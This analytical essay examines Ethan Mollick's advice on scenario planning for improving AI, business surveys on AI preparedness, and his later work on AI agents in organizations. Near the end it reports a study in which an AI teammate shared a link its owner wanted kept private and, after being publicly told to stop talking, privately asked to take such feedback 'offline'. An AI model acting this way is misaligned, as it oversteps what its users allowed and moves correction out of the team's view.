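A polished set of scenarios can also make managers too confident that they have covered everything. *Traditional business planning doesn't cut it anymore* describes a midsized company that drew a grid in 2019 with economic stability on one axis and technological innovation on the other. It wrote four scenarios, which were upended when generative AI arrived. The company had picked the right subject, but "technological innovation" was too broad to prompt anyone to think about machines that write.

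Often the exercise changes nothing. Managers at Fazer learned that people too easily ignore scenarios that aren't part of the normal strategy process, so the company had each of its businesses set out what it needed to address in every scenario. Automating the exercise may make this worse. A foresight practitioner commenting on the newsletter of the research group Forethought argued that the main value often comes from getting the relevant people together to think about the future, and that decision-makers could lose that skill if AI did it for them. This is a fair objection to Mollick's shortcut, because a manager who reads ChatGPT's report alone doesn't have to defend its assumptions to colleagues.

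### Evidence that it helps

The main argument for using AI in scenario planning is that it saves time and money. OODA Loop's *Applying GPTs and LLMs to Scenario Planning* relays the argument that people can examine only a few scenarios in depth, and that generative AI could help them examine more for much less money. The evidence comes largely from practitioners' experience. *AI-assisted scenario generation for strategic planning* (2023), which reflects on practice rather than reporting an experiment, concludes that ChatGPT can supply useful raw material at almost no cost but is unlikely to replace scenario writers entirely, because the results depend so much on the user's skill. A guide for experienced futurists from OECD OPSI, the OECD's public sector innovation unit, describes the techniques as unproven and warns that AI can write for users but doesn't think for them.

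The only figures come from Ramirez and colleagues, who estimate that AI cut the time needed to write the scenarios and make videos of them by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. These estimates cover one part of the work and have no comparison group, and two of the four authors are managers at the companies. The savings are believable because LLMs draft well, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

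Neither case shows whether scenario planning leads to better decisions. Fazer's managers had seen climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions. The exercise led them to consider what would happen if those efforts failed and the crops the company depends on suffered, but nobody measured whether their later choices were any better. Ramirez and colleagues note that strategic failure often goes with incorrect assumptions among senior managers. This is a good reason to examine assumptions, but it does not show that scenario planning corrects them. A proper test would give the same decision to teams with and without scenarios and compare the results years later.

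### The case that AI ends scenario planning

Stefan Michel, a dean at the business school IMD, argued in December 2023 that scenario planning no longer works for AI. He says it suited Shell because Shell had one critical uncertainty, whereas AI's future depends on many technologies that affect one another. He lists 24, from quantum computing to wearable devices, and uses ChatGPT to calculate that they can combine in 16,777,239 ways. He thinks that is too many for planners to write scenarios that are coherent, plausible and likely. He recommends that companies learn by using AI, under six headings: educate, embrace, execute, evolve, explore and evaluate.

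The figure is slightly wrong, since 24 technologies form 16,777,191 combinations of two or more, but the error does not affect the argument. The larger problem is that a planner does not need to follow every combination. The support firm's decision depends on one number, the share of cases that AI handles, and thousands of technological histories could lead to the same share. Michel also expects scenarios to be likely, which the Oxford method does not require. Ramirez and colleagues, who do not mention his article, conclude the opposite from the same uncertainty and call scenario planning "more necessary than ever".

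Michel is more convincing when he says that companies should learn by experiment. A firm that tries an AI tool on a few hundred support cases will learn more about that tool than it could from any scenario. But an experiment in 2026 cannot show what AI will do in 2030, so a firm still has to consider futures it cannot yet test when it makes commitments that are expensive to reverse, such as a five-year contract or a new building.

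## How business readers responded and what organizations did next

Most readers who commented on Mollick's essay agreed that organizations were not planning for better AI, but they disagreed about why. Dave Friedman wrote that people who staff institutions treat stability as the default and cannot imagine a very different future. A reader called M Flood described an experience that fits this explanation. A year after ChatGPT came out, Flood asked a friend at a government ministry overseeing universities whether anyone there was working on guidance for generative AI. "No one has even brought it up," the friend said, although lecturers they both knew were already swamped with AI-written coursework.

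Jeff Koenig thought the problem had nothing to do with AI. Koenig wrote, without giving a source, that more than 90% of businesses do no deep planning of any kind. If that is right, Mollick's three explanations are mostly unnecessary, because businesses that do no deep planning wouldn't do it for AI either.

Dan Schwarz agreed that firms were failing to plan for even a modest chance of improvement, but doubted that scenario analysis would help. Most of the scenario analysis he had seen at big firms seemed "unserious" and didn't really improve decisions. This is probably the most damaging objection, because a reader can accept Mollick's whole argument and still raise it, and nobody has yet produced evidence to answer it. Scott Smith, a futures professional with his own simulation tool, predicted that most people would pick the future they liked best and move on. Charles Handler was more positive,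 saying that Mollick's scenario-planning GPT gave him some great insight when he used it to prepare a talk on talent assessment.

Thom Markham argued that no one can build AGI because human intelligence is far more than the brain. His objection applies to only one of the four futures, so a planner who agrees with him still has to choose among the other three.

Much of the discussion was off topic, about why GPT-4o sometimes gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Readers tried the question on several models, got conflicting answers and suggested better prompts. Their curiosity was reasonable, but they were discussing what AI could not do at the time. Only about two dozen people commented, all of them readers of a newsletter about using AI. Most did not say what they do for a living, so their comments are more useful as arguments than as a sample of business opinion.

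The essay also reached people beyond the comment page. *Navigating the Unknown*, on business speaker Mark van Rijmenam's website The Digital Speaker, summarized it in a few paragraphs and compared ignoring AI's future to planning for a storm without checking the forecast. The comparison is a little off, since Mollick argued that no reliable forecast exists. The host of the SuperDataScience podcast later said the newsletter had nearly 400,000 subscribers, so the essay probably had many readers. Even so, journalists and academics seem to have paid more attention to Mollick's books and later articles than to this essay.

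### Whether organizations plan for better AI

Mollick claimed, based on conversations, that organizations were not planning for rapidly improving AI. To test this, a researcher would have to ask executives whether their long-term plans assume that AI will improve, and by how much. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover related subjects, such as current use, spending or risk.

The closest evidence of how business readers responded is a survey of 261 readers of The Information, a technology news site, in March and April 2025. The survey asked about four futures devised by the consulting firm EY, and respondents could apparently say they expected more than one. The Information published the results in *Four AI Futures for Enterprise Tech*, as partner content with EY.

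| EY's future | Expected within 12 months | Felt prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Growth: AI makes existing work faster and better | 72% | 63% |
| Transform: advanced AI reinvents businesses | 40% | 38% |
| Constraint: failures and regulation slow AI down | 15% | 28% |
| Collapse: a few AI providers dominate | 22% | 26% |

Of the respondents, 55% expected AI to reinvent businesses and their workforces within three years, but only 38% felt prepared for that, so at least 17% of all respondents expected it and did not feel ready. This gives Mollick only limited support, because respondents rated their own readiness and nearly half worked at companies with revenue under $10 million. EY also describes "Transform" sometimes as AGI running enterprises without people and sometimes as a looser kind of reinvention, so the 38% who felt prepared may have had quite different things in mind.

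Mollick had used recessions as an example of something organizations do plan for, and a survey of company directors allows a comparison with AI. Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) surveyed about 200 directors of American public companies. While 58% said their boards' crisis planning covered economic shocks and 51% said it covered technology-related disruption, only 27% said it covered "AI-related risks". Just 3% said their boards covered none of the listed scenarios, so Koenig's explanation does not fit public companies well, though it may fit small ones.

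The 27% may include boards that don't plan for better AI. An AI-related risk could be a chatbot that leaks customer data, and a board could rehearse for that while its ten-year strategy assumes that AI never changes. The directors seemed relaxed about larger changes, as only 7% named technological disruption as the greatest risk of 2026, while 25% named it as the greatest opportunity. According to Diligent's *Boards Double Down on Scenario Planning, but 90% Lack AI Tools* (2026), only 10% were using AI in their scenario planning, so few boards were using anything like Mollick's shortcut. Diligent sells AI software to boards, so it has a reason to call this a gap.

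Other surveys show that attention to AI is rising, but not what respondents assume about its future. Marks, Abrash and Probst (2025), in *Governance of AI*, reported that 31% of respondents to a Deloitte survey said AI was not on their board's agenda, down from 45% in the previous survey. Beasley, Branson and Pagach (2026), in *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks*, surveyed 1,735 executives in the fall of 2025. When asked about their current business model, about a quarter said generative AI was having a large effect on it.

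About 90% of chief executives in a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey believed AI would redefine success in their industry by 2028, according to Constellation Research's *CEOs take control of AI projects* (2026). But BCG classed about 70% of the chief executives as pragmatists, who invest only when they see evident value and low risk. A company that waits for evident value is in practice planning around the models it already has.

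Many executives also expected AI to produce results sooner than it did. The IBM Institute for Business Value surveyed 2,000 chief executives between February and April 2026 for *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026). In its 2024 survey, nearly half had expected generative AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026. In 2026, only 10% said AI agents were doing so, though 72% expected it by 2030. The comparison is loose because IBM changed its definition of advanced AI between the surveys. Still, it complicates Mollick's picture of leaders who ignore the future. Many had a forecast, but it was too optimistic about what their companies would get from AI, even though the models improved a great deal in that period. The report's advice to "expect unpredictable futures" is largely about quantum computing.

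BCG has gone further and told chief executives not to plan for AGI at all. In an article published after July 2026, it defines AGI as AI with the highest human skill in every kind of thinking, and argues that no strategy could prepare a company for it. BCG borrows from Pascal's wager, the argument that someone who cannot know the outcome should choose whatever has the most to gain. If AGI makes preparation worthless, leaders lose nothing by preparing only for AI that remains jagged. BCG credits Mollick's earlier work as one of its influences, but its conclusion is nearly the opposite of his advice to test a strategy against all four futures.

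The wager is sound if AGI makes every choice worthless, which is a strong assumption. A firm that avoids a 15-year lease on an office tower might still benefit from that choice if AI could do all its office work. BCG's argument also barely addresses AI that falls just short of its very demanding definition, the case a planner might most want to consider.

### What adoption figures show

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures don't measure whether businesses plan for better AI. A bank may use AI every day while assuming it will stay as it is, and a builder's managers might be holding off until something better arrives.

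Much of AI's effect has yet to appear in companies' accounts. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Loran (2026), in *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, contrasts this figure with the much larger share of employees who think AI helps them. Employees may be overestimating the benefit, keeping the time they save, or producing more of something their company cannot sell.

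### From scenarios to experiments

Business Insider's *Wharton professor Ethan Mollick says companies must make organizational changes* (October 2024) reported his view that individual use of AI was not enough. He set out a fuller plan in *Making AI Work* (2025), which divides the work among leadership, the "crowd" and a "lab".

The crowd is the whole workforce, because people who know a job well can quickly tell where AI helps with it. Mollick found that official company chatbots tended to reach only about 20% of workers, although more than 40% of workers admitted using AI on the job. Many hid their use because they feared punishment or layoffs, or suspected that their only reward would be more work. He therefore wanted leaders to describe what work would look like, reassure staff that no one would lose their job because someone revealed a time-saving method, and pay well for the best discoveries.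 The lab would be a small group of technical and non-technical staff who turn those discoveries into tools for everyone else.

One of the lab's tasks follows from the idea that AI will improve. Mollick suggests building a system in which AI agents run an entire business process, even though it will fail, and recording where it breaks. The lab then tries again with each new model. If AI improves, the company has a working prototype as soon as the models are good enough. If AI plateaus, the company loses what it spent on the prototype. This is a robust choice as long as prototypes stay cheap, and, like his impossibility list, it also shows whether AI is improving.

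Mollick wanted the lab to concentrate on building, "not analysis or abstract strategy". This is a change of emphasis from 2024, when he recommended scenarios, and it brings him closer to those who think companies learn more from using AI than from imagining its future.

Some evidence supports the organizational half of this advice. In an experiment described by Harvard, 515 high-growth startups all received access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of how companies built around AI organize their work, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The group that studied the cases grew faster. Since both groups had the same tools, the difference probably came from knowing what to reorganize. A large company has much more to reorganize than a startup, though, so the effect there could be weaker or slower.

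MIT Sloan reported research comparing two established organizations. At one, which the research calls NE Health, staff kept experimenting and had 141 organization-wide AI applications in use. NE Health ran continuing workshops and gave important projects dedicated experts. The other, LegalCo, offered initial training and limited support afterwards. The two may also differ in many ways besides training, so the comparison illustrates how training might affect AI use but does not test it.

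### From chatbots to agents

Mollick's second book on AI, *Co-Existence: The Next Phase of AI*, came out on 20 October 2026, 30 months after *Co-Intelligence*. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), he contrasts the chatbots of the first book with the agents of the second. He gave Claude a couple of sentences of suggestions for the post's charts, and it divided the research, graphing and layout among other agents. Claude also corrected his arithmetic when he was about to call the post "28 months".

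In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), published three weeks earlier, Mollick admitted a fairly large mistake. For about a year he had advised people to act as managers of AI agents, deciding how to delegate work and organize the agents. He wrote that AI had since learned to organize the work itself. Elaborate prompts had likewise lost much of their value once models could plan their own steps.

Mollick made this mistake even though he expected AI to improve and had been telling others to expect it for years. He assumed that people would still have to do the managing for a while, and he suspects he thought so because he teaches managers. A planner can work through all four futures and make the same mistake by assuming rapid progress in general but not in the work they know best.

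### Fast teams in slow companies

On 30 November 2026, Mollick published *The Organizational AI Gap*, which draws on conversations with executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively, including a manufacturer, a software firm, a consultancy and a bank. In almost every company, he writes, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive than they were a year earlier. They finish projects that used to take dozens of people months, and in the process they intrude on the work of the legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments. This has led to infighting rather than a company-wide boom.

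Executives gave him the range of ten to a hundred, and he does not report how anyone measured it. Executives who have bet heavily on AI are likely to remember their best teams, and finishing a project in a week is worth little if nobody needed it. The general pattern is more believable than the numbers, partly because it would explain the flat profit figures. Suppose a company of 10,000 equally productive people has five such teams of three. If those 15 people became ten times as productive, the company's output would rise by about 1.4%. If they became a hundred times as productive, it would rise by about 15%, but only if the rest of the company could use everything they made.

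Speeding up one part of a project often can't speed up the whole project by as much. Suppose a project needs ten weeks of building and ten weeks of legal review, security checks and approvals. If AI makes the building ten times faster, the project takes 11 weeks instead of 20. If AI makes it a hundred times faster, the project still takes 10.1 weeks. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, when AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If half the work stays at its old speed, the project can never go more than twice as fast, however good AI becomes.

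A company that planned only around AI ability would treat the ten-times and hundred-times cases as different futures, although moving from one to the other would save it less than a week. Cutting the approvals from ten weeks to two would save eight weeks, even if AI never improved again. But some of those approvals exist for good reasons, and AI that produces work faster also produces mistakes faster.

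Mollick argues that AI is still a "single-player" technology. If 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI, he says, the company has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organization. He and Lilach Mollick, his wife and collaborator, sort four alternatives by whether AI acts as a participant or a shared tool, and by whether it fits the company's existing structure or changes it. The mildest is an AI teammate, and the most radical are "dark and twilight factories", where agents carry out whole projects with little or no human involvement. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Learning to work together with AI*, describes the other two as shared skills, where people work separately but draw on common knowledge, and an organizational operating system that coordinates the company's work.

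Even the mildest version is difficult. Mollick describes a study in which Google researchers placed an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months. It got a lot of work done, but it also posted a link to an unfinished poster that its owner wanted kept private, and it bothered senior people with minor problems. When an engineering lead told it in front of the team to stop talking, it sent a private message asking to take such feedback "offline". More capable models may learn these unwritten rules of teamwork too, as they learned to organize agents. Until they do, a high score on a test of individual work is weak evidence of how well a model will fit into a department.

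Practitioners have engaged more with this later work than with the 2024 essay. Hoeijmakers, who helps develop AI systems for organizations, recognized much of it from his own work and suggested that companies bring their fastest teams together with people who understand the wider organization. In an article in The Economist, Mollick blamed cautious IT departments and risk-averse processes for holding AI back. Microsoft responded to the article, agreeing that the gap between what models can do and what companies deploy is enormous. Hoeijmakers and Microsoft both have a commercial interest in companies using more AI, but they may still be right about the obstacles.

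An established company may have some time to work through those obstacles if its competitors face them too, but a new company of three people can use the same models and has far fewer departments to consult.
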